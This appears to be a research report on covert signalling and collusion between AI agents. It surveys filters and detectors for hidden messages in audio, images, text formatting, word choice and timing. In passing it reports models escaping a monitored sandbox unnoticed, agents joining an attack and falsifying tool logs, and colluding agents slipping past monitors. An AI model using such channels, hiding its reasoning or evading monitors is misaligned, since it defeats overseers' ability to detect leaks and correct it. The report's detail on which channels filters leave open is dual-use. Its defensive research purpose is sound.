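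In another test, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, which are not counted as attempts, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

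OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links models' ability to reason without writing to improvements in the base model, before any further training. It also finds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give models more control over what their written reasoning shows. Companies are unlikely to give up better base models or reinforcement learning, so both abilities will probably keep growing.

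A model that needs to write down less of its reasoning could presumably also work out a code for another agent without revealing it in its written reasoning, although the AISI tests did not examine this. Written reasoning has so far been one of the best sources of evidence about why agents communicate. Investigators of the OpenAI incident could read the agents' reasoning about the message board and their decisions to join the attack. If the agents had reasoned silently, the investigators would still have had the 70,000 messages, but much less evidence to explain them.

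## Filtering agents' audio, formatting and timing

An operator who can't tell why two agents are communicating can still filter what they send. The browser filter against beacons could remove all sound above 18 kHz, whatever it carried, because listeners would miss almost nothing. A filter for agents would work equally well if the hidden message were in a part of their output that nobody else needed.

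The outbound filter that Metere described in May 2026 covers sound, images, text and timing, but its results warrant some caution. He is the sole author, and his company, Enclawed, has a product that includes the filter. He wrote all fifteen hidden signals used in the tests, and each of the main text tests had only 20 trials. A signal that got through one time in ten would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. More trials might not have helped much, because most of the text stages treat the same message the same way every time. Signals written by someone trying to beat the filter would have been a better test.

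Metere designed the filter against an attacker who has taken control of an agent, for instance through a poisoned web page, but not of the machine it runs on. He assumes the attacker knows how the filter works. Each text message passes through a series of stages, and each stage can let it through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. If a stage crashes while enforcing its rules, the filter cancels the message so that the fault doesn't open a channel. Sound and images have their own filters.

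### Sound

The audio filter splits a clip into its component frequencies, deletes everything below 20 Hz or above 20 kHz, and puts the rest back together. It also deletes sounds too faint, relative to the loudest part of the clip, for a listener to notice. In Metere's tests, the filter reduced the receiver's accuracy in reading the bits of an ultrasonic signal from 100% to 52.7%, little better than guessing. For a signal hidden in very faint audible tones, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 51.1%.

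The receiver's small advantage at 52.7% is almost certainly luck, since the filter had deleted the frequencies that carried the message. Metere reports no remaining capacity after correcting for small samples. If the advantage were real, it would carry about 0.002 bits per signal. At 50 signals per second, the rate in one of Metere's illustrations, that could leak a 512-bit encryption key in about 80 minutes.

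However, the filter leaves the band from 18 to 20 kHz in place, so it would have let SilverPush's beacons through unless they were very faint. Metere's test signals were all above 20 kHz. An operator could remove the beacons' band as well by lowering the cutoff to 18 kHz.

Filtering is harder when an agent signals in sound that people can hear, because removing the audible band would also remove speech and music. The tones in the GibberLink video were obvious to anyone listening, but a sender could also disguise data as music. Metere considered using software to tell real audio from disguised data and decided that it would not work. A careful sender could imitate whatever features the software checked for, and ordinary music would cause too many false positives.

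He therefore relies on approved audio sources, such as a particular speech synthesiser. When the system starts, the operator specifies which sources the system trusts and which kinds of media it may send. An approved source attaches a digital signature to each clip, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature covers a short fingerprint calculated from the clip, so nobody can reuse it for a different clip.

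Before releasing a clip, the filter checks that the fingerprint matches, that the operator has authorised this kind of media, and that the signature comes from a trusted key. A clip that passes all three checks goes out unchanged. The filter removes the inaudible parts of any other clip. Metere tried six combinations of valid and invalid signatures, fingerprints and media types, and only the fully valid clip passed unchanged. If the operator never sets up a list of trusted sources, the filter exempts no clips from this removal.

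A signature shows where a clip came from, but not whether it contains a hidden message. If an agent has hidden a message in its choice of words, the speech synthesiser will read those words out and sign the result, so the operator would have to filter the text before it reached the synthesiser. Metere acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an approved source can have it sign anything until someone restarts it.

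Signed clips also skip the ultrasound filter. This seems unnecessary, because an approved source could remove ultrasound before signing the clip and listeners would hear no difference.

Unsigned audible sound is a bigger gap. Metere says his filter defeated the audible data tones he tried, but he gives no figures and doesn't claim that this would hold in general. In his own demonstration, a three-note chord passed through the filter unchanged, and data sent as equally loud tones would presumably pass too. He also offers the option of dropping all unsigned audio, which would suit an operator whose agents speak only through one synthesiser, but not one whose agents forward customers' recordings.

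### Why a telephone call can't carry ultrasound

Ordinary telephone calls filter out ultrasound without any action by the operator. A digital telephone line traditionally samples sound 8,000 times a second, which limits it to frequencies up to 4 kHz, half the sampling rate. Carrying even the lowest beacon frequency, 18 kHz, would require more than 36,000 samples a second.

If an 18 kHz tone reached the sampling stage, the person at the other end would hear a 2 kHz whistle, because the two tones give the same measurements when sampled 8,000 times a second. Telephone equipment prevents this by removing high frequencies before it samples the sound. "HD" calls usually take 16,000 samples a second, which raises the frequency limit only to 8 kHz. Some internet calling software takes 48,000 and could in principle carry a beacon, although compression might remove it.

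Two voice agents on an ordinary call therefore can't signal to each other by ultrasound, but they can use audible sound instead. Dial-up modems sent tens of thousands of bits per second through telephone lines using only audible frequencies. Modern mobile networks compress speech in ways that would damage a modem's signal, but even a small fraction of a modem's speed would be enough to send a key in seconds.

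### Images

A digital picture records finer differences in colour than people can see, so a filter can remove more from images than from audible sound without people noticing. Metere's image filter reduces the number of possible levels in each colour channel from 256 to 64. No value changes by more than two steps, which is too little to notice, but accuracy fell to about 50% for the receivers of the two kinds of fine-detail signal he tested.

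A gentler version with 128 levels stopped only the finest signal. When the sender switched to slightly larger differences, the receiver again read every bit. A sender could presumably get past the 64-level version with even larger differences. The operator could respond by removing more detail, but Metere judges the next step borderline perceptible. The detail has no boundary between useful and spare parts like the one at 18 kHz in audio.

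An agent could send a signal across a series of images by varying their order or their overall brightness. The filter prevents signalling through order by putting unsigned images into an order the agent doesn't control. Metere only limits how much information brightness can carry, since giving every image the same brightness would ruin them. With his default of eight brightness levels, each image can carry at most 3 bits this way, so a 512-bit key would take at least 171 images.

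### Formatting and word choice

Some features of text are as dispensable as ultrasound. A message can contain characters that don't appear on the screen, or letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones. Programs also exchange data as labelled fields whose order usually makes no difference. Metere's filter deletes the invisible characters, replaces the look-alike letters and puts the fields in a standard order. Most messages in English look the same to the reader after filtering.

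Other features sometimes matter. In Python code, the spaces at the start of a line determine which commands belong together, so a filter that tidied them could break a program. Writers choose words for their precise meaning, and a long string of apparently random characters may be a genuine attachment. Metere's default settings therefore enforce only the stages he considers harmless and one that blocks passwords and similar secrets. The other stages record what they would have done without changing the message.

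| Where the signal was hidden | Capacity removed with default settings | Capacity removed with every stage enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (two types) | 100% | 100% |
| Text-direction controls | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Blocks of encoded data | 0% | 100% |

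Metere reports that the filter removed an average of 60.2% of the capacity with default settings and 100% with every stage enforced. The 60.2% figure doesn't quite follow from the results he lists. The filter closed five of nine text channels completely and left the other four completely open, which gives an average of 55.6%. He says his average covers eleven channels, more than he lists, so it presumably includes a result he left out.

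The average is a poor measure of how safe an operator would be. Metere assumes that the attacker knows how the filter works. Such an attacker would send the whole message through one of the four channels that the default settings leave open, rather than spread it evenly over all the channels.

Metere describes the difference between 60.2% and 100% as the measured amount of extra leakage accepted to guarantee no false positives when an operator first installs the filter. He didn't measure what users would lose if the operator enforced every stage, because he ran no comparable test on innocent messages. He expects strict settings to rewrite or block some legitimate traffic, such as long blocks of code, carefully formatted tables, attached data files and charts. He advises running the stricter stages in recording mode first to see what they would have changed, then turning them on for one destination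 at a time.

The filter flagged every hidden signal in the table, even with default settings, but this is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. A stage that reacted to any word with a common synonym would flag nearly every hidden message, but also nearly every innocent one.

### How harmless is harmless normalisation?

Independent work mostly supports Metere's view that invisible characters are safe to remove. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* finds that one group of them, called tags, has no remaining legitimate use except in certain flag emoji. An operator who strips tags might turn Scotland's flag into a plain black one, which is a minor loss. Other invisible characters matter more in some languages. Persian spelling, for example, uses one to keep neighbouring letters from joining, and text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English may need others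 to control its direction.

Shill and Nandi (2026) tested this kind of cleaning in *Attacking Only Half the Data* because the same tricks can confuse software for detecting AI-written text. They inserted invisible characters into documents and then stripped them out, which restored 97% of the documents exactly. The rest differed only because the cleaning also standardised some of the original characters.

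Shill and Nandi had more trouble with look-alike letters. A hand-picked table of 47 replacements removed only 61.8% of the substituted letters, while the full list published by Unicode, the body that maintains the standard for digital text, removed 98.0%. But when they applied the full list to ordinary human writing, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more of it as AI-written. The short table caused no such increase. An operator therefore has to choose between a cautious table that an attacker can get around and a thorough one that damages ordinary text. Metere's 100% result for look-alike letters presumably depends on his test using letters that were in his table.

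### Rewriting the words

Metere built two alternatives for handling word choice. The simpler one uses fixed rules to reduce each set of equivalent expressions to a single version, so an agent can't signal by choosing between them. In a separate test of 40 trials per signal, it reduced the receiver's accuracy from nearly 100% to 51.6% for synonyms, contractions and active or passive voice. Since Metere wrote both the rules and the signals, the test can't show how well the rules would work on expressions he hadn't thought of.

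The other alternative has a language model rephrase the entire message, which should also remove signals in sentence structure and style. Metere argues that this is stronger but left it out of his measurements because a model's output varies between runs. Unlike the other stages, this one can be switched off by anyone who can make the model fail, because the original message goes out unchanged when the model is unavailable. The message may also contain instructions that influence the model rephrasing it.

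Two independent tests from 2026 suggest that rewriting helps but is not equivalent to the beacon filter. Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting weakened hidden signalling between recent models but did not stop it, and that it changed some of the facts.

The other test examined how to decide which messages to rewrite. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) generated ordinary answers with two small open models and made versions that carried hidden messages. They compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only those a detector flagged. The detector relied partly on how predictable the wording was, as measured by two other language models.

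When the filter rewrote everything, it stopped the receiver from recovering 103 of the 104 complete messages hidden in synonyms. When it rewrote only flagged answers, with the detector set to keep false positives to about 1%, it stopped only one, because the detector almost never triggered a rewrite. A more sensitive setting protected better but also altered 35 of 104 innocent answers. At that rate, an agent sending 1,000 innocent messages a day would have more than 300 rewritten.

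In these figures, a message with even one wrong bit counts as stopped, though a sender using error correction might still have got it through. Dimgba and Williams point out that failing to recover the whole message doesn't mean that nothing leaked. They also let a simulated attacker switch to a different type of signal after a failure. The attacker recovered more bits that way, but the improvement was not statistically significant in a sample of 48 answers.

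An operator can do without a detector by rewriting every message. The changes may be acceptable in routine notifications, but probably not in a legal contract, where a synonym can change an obligation.

A fixed format can be a better solution where the work allows it. Instead of writing a paragraph, an agent fills in a form whose fields accept only certain values. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, compared several defences by how much better than blind guessing a decoder could read a hidden signal:

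| Defence | Decoder's advantage over guessing | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 points | 62.5% |
| Rewriting each message | 24.1 points | 59.7% |
| Cleaning up the formatting | 18.1 points | 74.8% |
| Fixed format | 0 points | 83.3% |

The fixed format did best on both measures, which is surprising because one would expect a security restriction to interfere with the agents' work. This may be partly because the scoring rewarded correctly structured answers. The evidence is also fairly weak, since Tailor worked alone, used small open models and compared these defences with his own system. But the ranking makes sense, because a fixed format gives an agent fewer choices to begin with, whereas rewriting has to undo choices the agent has already made.

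### Timing

The defences that work best against covert timing channels delay agents' messages. Hardly anyone needs a message to leave at a particular millisecond, so exact timing seems as dispensable as ultrasound, but people do need messages to arrive soon.

One easy defence is to round the time at which each message leaves, say to the next whole second. When Metere tested rounding, about a fifth of the channel's capacity remained. The agent can no longer control the exact moment, but it can still influence which second the message falls into by writing a little earlier or later. Metere also offers a random delay. A longer permitted delay blurs the signal more, but he treats this as an easy supplement, not a way to close the channel.

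Light defences have also performed poorly against side channels. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack in which an eavesdropper tries to infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from packet sizes and timing. The researchers tested random padding, sending several words at a time and injecting dummy packets. On the services where these defences were least effective, each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98%. The same defences would probably do even worse against two colluding agents, which could choose clearer signals.

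Metere's stronger defence is to release messages at a fixed pace. The filter queues them and releases one at each clock tick, whatever the agent did. In his test, the receiver then saw the same interval every time and learned nothing.

The result depends on the agent writing fast enough to keep the queue full. Metere's filter keeps messages at least one tick apart, but it sends nothing when the queue is empty, so an agent could write slowly and signal with the longer gaps. With a tick every ten seconds, an agent that either sends a message or stays silent at each tick could transmit up to one bit per tick, or a 512-bit key in about 85 minutes.

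The usual remedy is to fill the gaps with dummy messages, which Metere's filter can do but doesn't by default. Dummies work well against an eavesdropper who can't tell them from real messages, but less well when the receiver is the agent the messages are addressed to. That agent has to know which messages to act on, so it can ignore the dummies and still see when the real ones came.

Sending messages at a fixed pace makes users wait. With the same ten-second tick, the last of six messages written at once would go out at least 50 seconds after the first. That delay would hardly matter for an overnight report, but a customer talking to a voice agent would hang up. Metere leaves his strongest timing defence off by default for this reason. *AgenticOS* proposes collecting requests into fixed time windows and also warns of extra delay, but the design has not been built and nobody has measured the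 delay.

A faster network changes the figures considerably. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers the traffic leaving a large group of AI computers, where a device could hold packets for 10 milliseconds before releasing them. At 100 gigabits per second, up to 625,000 small packets could fit into that time. A sender could convey about 19 bits every 10 milliseconds, or 1,900 bits per second, by choosing how many packets to send. It could convey far more through the order of packets on different connections.

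The proposed solution is to send a fixed number of packets on each connection in every window, always in the same order. A person would never notice a delay of 10 milliseconds, so the wait this schedule adds matters little here, but the schedule uses network capacity even when there is nothing to send. The main remaining timing signal is when connections open and close.

### What no filter can remove

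That remaining signal is one example of what a fixed pace leaves behind. Of the four channels that *AgenticOS* lists, a fixed pace deals only with the time between calls. The other three are whether to send anything, how much to send and which of several acceptable answers to give, and an agent has to make these choices to do its job.

An operator can restrict the first choice by requiring a report at set times, even when the report is "nothing new". This works for a stock check but not for an agent that must raise an alarm when something goes wrong, because the alarm is useful only if the agent can otherwise stay silent.

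To obscure the length of output, *AgenticOS* proposes sending it in fixed-size blocks and filling up the last block with random data. If a reply can take up between one and eight blocks, an eavesdropper who sees only the number of blocks learns at most 3 bits. But padding, like dummy messages, doesn't work against a colluding receiver, which must separate the text from the padding to read it and so learns the true length. To limit what such a receiver can learn, the operator has to restrict the text itself, for example with a form that always has the same fields.

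The choice among acceptable answers is the hardest to take away. Tailor shows that if an agent can freely choose among $M$ equally acceptable answers, and the receiver can tell them apart, each choice can carry

$$\log_2 M$$

bits. Two options give 1 bit, four give 2 and sixteen give 4. No amount of tidying changes this, because all the options are properly formatted and true. In his experiments, hidden signals were easiest to read in planning and negotiation, at about 35 points above guessing, compared with 2 points for summaries. He attributes the difference largely to how many acceptable options a task leaves open.

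He suggests letting a fixed rule or a public random number decide between equally good options. Suppose an agent has to propose a meeting and four times would suit everyone. If the operator's software picks one of the four, the agent can't use the choice to send information. This resembles Lampson's purchase order, in which the customer, not the service, determines what appears on the bill. His method requires the software to know all the acceptable options, which is realistic for meeting times but not for a business plan, because an operator who could list every acceptable plan would have little need for an agent to write one.

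An operator can ration hidden data that it can't remove, and official limits on covert channels also allow some leakage. Metere's filter gives each destination an allowance of suspected hidden bits, which refills at a set rate. A block of encoded data uses up to 6 bits per character, so 100 characters could use 600 bits. Once the allowance runs out, the filter delays or cancels further suspicious messages. It is designed to overestimate, so a harmless attachment can also use up the allowance. It counts only what it flags as suspicious, so it would miss data hidden in a sensible choice between two good answers.

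For those choices, the operator has to limit how often the agent sends messages. With four acceptable answers each time, an agent needs 256 messages to leak a 512-bit key. That takes a little over four hours at one message a minute, and almost eleven days at one an hour. In eleven days the operator could have replaced the key several times, but few people would want to work with an agent that slow.

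## Detecting a covert channel from its receiver and its effects

If an operator can't close a channel without making its agents much less useful, it can still try to detect whether anyone is using the channel. Arp and colleagues could detect ultrasonic beacons because everyday sound has little energy above 18 kHz. A message hidden in an agent's choice of words is harder to detect because it is mixed into ordinary text and can, in principle, match the statistics of that text exactly.

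### How well hidden text can blend in

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed judging steganography by how much it changes what a sender would otherwise write. Let $P$ be the probabilities of the messages an innocent sender might produce, and $Q$ the probabilities when the sender is hiding something in them. Cachin measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SoniControl used to compare a new sound with the background:

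$$\varepsilon = D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, every message is as likely from one sender as from the other, and no test of the messages can beat guessing. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem uses this to set a ceiling for any monitor that sees only what agents send and do. If the monitor's false positive rate is $\alpha$, then

$$\text{share of covert cases detected} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

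Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.005 per message, using natural logarithms. The square root is then 0.05, so no monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch more than 5.1% of the hidden messages. Judging many messages together raises this ceiling. Over 100 independent messages, the divergences add up to 0.5 and the ceiling is about 50%. If the monitor sees only a quarter of those messages, the ceiling is about 25%.

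Hiding more data generally pushes the messages further from normal, so fast leaks should be easier to catch than slow ones. But Anwar and colleagues point out that some schemes bring that distance, $\varepsilon$, to zero, and that modern generative models make these schemes increasingly practical. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's construction gives the weaker guarantee that no feasible computation will tell its messages from normal ones.

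The monitor also has to know $P$. Arp and colleagues estimated it for music from 1,500 songs, and SoniControl used the previous few seconds of sound. Anwar and colleagues call estimating $P$ for a language model's reasoning circular, because the monitor must already know which samples are innocent in order to collect them. Normal writing also differs between models, so a reference built from one may not suit another. In practice, researchers often ask another language model whether the text looks suspicious. This can miss hidden messages that look ordinary and flag strange wording that is a harmless result of training.

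### What normal-looking messages can certify

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues assume the monitor has solved the reference problem. It has the exact frequency with which an honest sender would write each message, but not the private record behind each one.

Suppose an assistant ends half its messages with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes". The choice might be random, or it might depend on whether the customer's file contains a diagnosis that half of all customers have. Both cases produce the same mix of endings, and the recipient can do its job equally well in both. Only someone who can compare each ending with the customer's file could tell the two cases apart. An outside auditor usually can't make that comparison, because seeing the file would disclose the diagnosis.

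Pandey and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a monitor knows only the overall mix of messages, the leak could be anything from zero to a maximum that depends on how much the messages and the private information vary. The uncertainty disappears only when either the messages or the private information doesn't vary.

They also ran an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It read synthetic incident reports and told a receiver which of 16 routes each report should take. The reports also contained administrative details that the receiver didn't need, and a compromised version of the sender leaked one bit of this information. The bit got through in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender, so the receiver's performance gave no useful warning of the leak.

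The team then scored several monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random covert case as more suspicious than a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A second compromised sender kept the mix of messages almost unchanged and still conveyed the bit in 97.7% of rounds.

| Monitor | AUC, first sender | AUC, second sender |
|---|---|---|
| General checks of the text, one message | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
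| Knows how the sender leaks, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows how the sender leaks, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Also knows the private bit, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Even the monitor that scored 0.972 caught only 56% of the covert batches when its alarm was set to go off for about one honest batch in 64. It also required advance knowledge of the leaking method, which few operators would have.

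For the first type of sender, Pandey and colleagues show that when the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the detectable change is proportional to how much honest messages already reveal about the bit. Training honest agents to reveal less therefore makes a dishonest one harder to detect.

The last row of the table is more encouraging for an operator that holds the private records, since it can compare them with what its agents send. The comparison can still fail if the sender and receiver share a secret key. Pandey and colleagues had more success restricting the messages than watching them. When they reduced each message to a standard form naming the route, the receiver made exactly the same decisions, but the decoder's accuracy on the private bit fell to 49.95%.

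### Measuring the effect of a message

In Simmons's story, a warden who finds nothing odd in the prisoners' letters might still notice that both have started digging. Anwar and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement.

An auditor gives the same message to two agents. One is the receiver, which may be able to decode it. The other, which they call the Sentinel, is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with known answers, once with the message and once without. If $U$ is the best score an agent can reach, the message's value to the receiver is

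$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(\text{with message}) - U_{\text{rec}}(\text{without message})$$

and $I_{\text{sen}}$ is the same calculation for the Sentinel. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between them, and dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

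For example, suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 30 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 0.75, which means the Sentinel could not use three quarters of the help the message gave the receiver.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips and rewarded it for writing its reasoning in code words. Reading this reasoning improved the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that had never learned the code words gained almost nothing, for a normalised gap of 0.92. One that had learned half of them gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. When the Sentinel was an identical copy of the model, the gap was about zero.

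The researchers taught a single model the code and had it both write and read the messages, so this was not a channel between agents. They say the method extends easily to two agents, and the experiment by Dineen and colleagues suggests what that might look like. The receiver in that experiment, without its memory of earlier rounds, would make a good Sentinel because it is otherwise the same model as the receiver with the memory. The summaries raised accuracy about 74 points above chance with the memory and hardly at all without it, so the normalised gap would be close to 1.

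The measure complements statistical tests because it has a different weakness. Statistical tests have the most trouble detecting a sender that hides very little information. The gap depends on how much the hidden information helps, so even a single decisive bit can produce a large gap.

### What the auditor must know

To measure the gap, an auditor must be able to intercept a message, replay it to both agents and see what they would do without letting them actually do it. This is practical for text and for many tool calls, which can run in a sandbox. It is harder when the receiver belongs to another company.

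The auditor also has to choose a task that the hidden information would help with, and know the right answers. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the auditor would already have to suspect that the sender was leaking the identity of the malicious connection. Anwar and colleagues showed how much the choice of task matters by scrambling the words in some worked problems while leaving the numbers readable. The Sentinel could still use the text to find the answers, so the gap on that task stayed near zero, and an auditor who tested only the answers would have passed the text. The gap rose sharply on a second task, which was to tell whether the text contained remarks about being under evaluation.

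Choosing the Sentinel is also difficult. If it is less able than the receiver, it may get less out of an innocent message, which would look like steganography. In one test the error went the other way, because a small model with a lower starting score gained more from readable text than the receiver did, making the gap negative. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels. If the gap persists even with very capable ones, a difference in ability becomes a less likely explanation.

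A receiver that suspects a test could also ignore the hidden information, or wait until the test is over to act on it. The researchers argue that ignoring it convincingly is hard, because the receiver would have to match the score of a Sentinel it can't see. They have no similar argument against waiting, which they describe as the main security weakness of their approach.

Improper information can get through even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, the team trained a model to summarise loan applications and then predict the decisions from its summaries. The decisions in the training data depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries were not supposed to mention. The model learned to suggest the decision through its tone, and its predictions were right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the proper rule based on income and expenses. An ordinary model read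 the tone just as well, so the gap was not positive, and by the researchers' definition this was not steganography. An operator who had forbidden the use of nationality would still want to know about the signal. The measure finds information that a trusted model can't use, so it can miss a signal that such a model can read but the overseer hasn't noticed.

Mavroudis and colleagues also detected a beacon receiver by its effects, when they intercepted a report from the History GK app that showed the phone was a receiver. This was easier than detecting a covert channel between AI agents, because they knew which sound to play and the report contained the beacon's code.

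### Detectors that need only behaviour

Researchers have built several detectors for collusion between agents. Collusion only partly overlaps with covert signalling, because agents can collude in plain language and a covert channel can leak a password without being part of a larger scheme. The detectors differ most in the access they need.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks mainly at what agents do. Its agents share tasks such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients, and the auditor can calculate a score for each task. An agent's *regret* is how much better it could have done by making its best choice while everyone else's choices stayed the same. A suspected group has an advantage over the other agents if its average regret is lower than theirs.

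For each of 19 models, the team gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of agents that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the models. An AI judge also rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its rating rose by a point or more in only two. When the team told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both measures rose in 15 of the 19.

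Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agents' actions can reveal collusion that doesn't show in their messages. The result from agents that weren't told to collude is weak support for this. Any rise in advantage counted, however small, while the judge's rating had to rise by a full point. If the private channel had made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would still have risen in 11 or more models about a third of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel, which might help two agents coordinate innocently.

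The method works only if the task has an explicit score and the auditor already knows which agents to suspect. It would also miss a leak that doesn't affect the task. For example, an agent that passed on a customer's password while scheduling meetings perfectly would have no unusual regret.

Tailor's earlier detector, Audit the Whisper, also works from the outside. According to Ghanem, it looks for statistical links across the agents' repeated runs but adapts only to codes from a fixed family, and its tests used agents without tools.

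### Detectors that read a model's internal state

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers to recognise a property, such as whether the model is lying. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) put a probe on every agent in a group and combined the probes' scores. They also released NARCBench, a set of scenarios for testing such detectors.

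They trained the probes on committee discussions, then tested them on blackjack games in which agents secretly passed card counts through public signals. The best way of combining the scores reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models. Claude models reading the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples of the kind of code in use. With examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

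No single way of combining the scores worked best everywhere, so an operator would not have known in advance which to use. The probes also transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed. This limitation is serious because text monitors may also do badly on uninstructed collusion. In one such environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

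A more basic problem is that the colluding agents in NARCBench had all been told to collude, and the honest ones had not. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the probes were detecting this instruction rather than the collusion itself. They ran committees of three to eight agents that had to choose between two options, and told some members to push secretly for the wrong one. They then added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it.

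The published type of probe did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46). A probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained with refusers as innocent examples separated the two perfectly. But when they removed the instruction from the agents' context and scored the same messages again, its AUC fell to 0.61. Removing the instruction also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the fall. In repeats with two other models and a code-review task, the AUC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

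Mohsin and Rahman also measured how many attempts each detector caught before the committee voted, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%:

| Detector | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of which option each agent supports | Public messages | 5% |
| Published type of probe | Activations | 6% |
| Best AI judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | Activations | 45% |
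| Probe trained with refusers | Activations | 86% |

The best probe's 86% depends largely on its access to the instruction, which a monitor that could read the agents' prompts would see anyway. The probe is more useful when the monitor can't see the instruction, for instance because an attacker has inserted it into a document the agent reads. The probe in the fourth row comes closer to detecting a decision to collude, because it was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join in.

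The paper presents the classifier in the first row as an upper limit on what public positions can reveal, since in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. The AI judge caught five times as many attempts from the same messages, so the text reveals more than the positions alone. The judge may have picked up on tone or hedging.

A covert channel's effects are easiest to detect after the harm is done. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

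Probes can also detect a goal that isn't in any prompt. Mohsin and Rahman trained some models to collude and gave them ordinary instructions, and their best probe separated these models from honest ones with an AUC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold they had set earlier, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. On a set of episodes in which agents had begun to collude without instructions and discussed it openly, the probe did no better than guessing, while a word-counting classifier reached 0.89.

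All of this requires access to every agent's activations. A company that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have that access, although the model's developer does.

### Detectors for agents from several organisations

Nobody has that access when agents from competing companies interact in a shared marketplace. Ghanem published a monitor design for this case in August 2026. The monitor has access only to messages, tool calls and timing, and perhaps not to all of them.

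The detector would check over many runs whether an agent's output predicts some outcome, such as who wins an auction. It would shuffle the agents' identities to see whether a pattern depends on which agent did what. Other checks would compare the wording with a model of normal text and look for regularities in timing and tool calls. To escape detection, colluding agents would have to avoid all these signs at once.

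The operator would set the alarm threshold by scoring episodes known to be innocent and choosing a value that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed. This again raises the problem of finding innocent samples. Ghanem proposes testing the detector against an opponent that keeps revising its code to lower its score, which would be a harder test than Metere's fixed set of signals. He labels the figures in his paper as placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design works. He expects it to perform poorly on slow signals and on messages that agents spread over several sessions.

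### Looking for the receiver

Searching apps for fragments of SilverPush's listening code worked because a phone needs software to decode a beacon, and SilverPush had given many developers the same software.

An agent may need no separate component to decode covert messages. The ability can sit in the same parameters that let a model write emails, which leaves a scanner no distinct part to recognise. It may not even require special training. When Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, the gap was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. One explanation they offer is that models from the same family share tendencies that help them read each other's codes.

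Some receivers do depend on a component that an investigator can find. The receiver in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues failed without its memory, so that memory was the equivalent of SilverPush's library. An investigator who opened it would have found only approved summaries and the results of past choices, with nothing labelled as a code. But an operator can delete a memory without understanding it. Clearing the memories of agents that handle secrets would force a pair to learn its code again, though the agents would also lose any legitimate experience stored there.

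Prompts are the easiest part to inspect, and an instruction to collude may be written there in plain language. Tool logs are also worth checking, because an agent that decodes messages by running a program leaves the program in its log unless it falsifies the record, as some agents in the OpenAI incident did. Logs are more reliable if a system outside the agents' control records them.

Such logs should cover what agents read as well as what they write, because a channel through a shared resource works only if the receiver visits that resource. In OpenAI's package store, hundreds of agents were presumably looking up folder names that had nothing to do with the software they needed. An operator could search for such lookups without understanding the messages.

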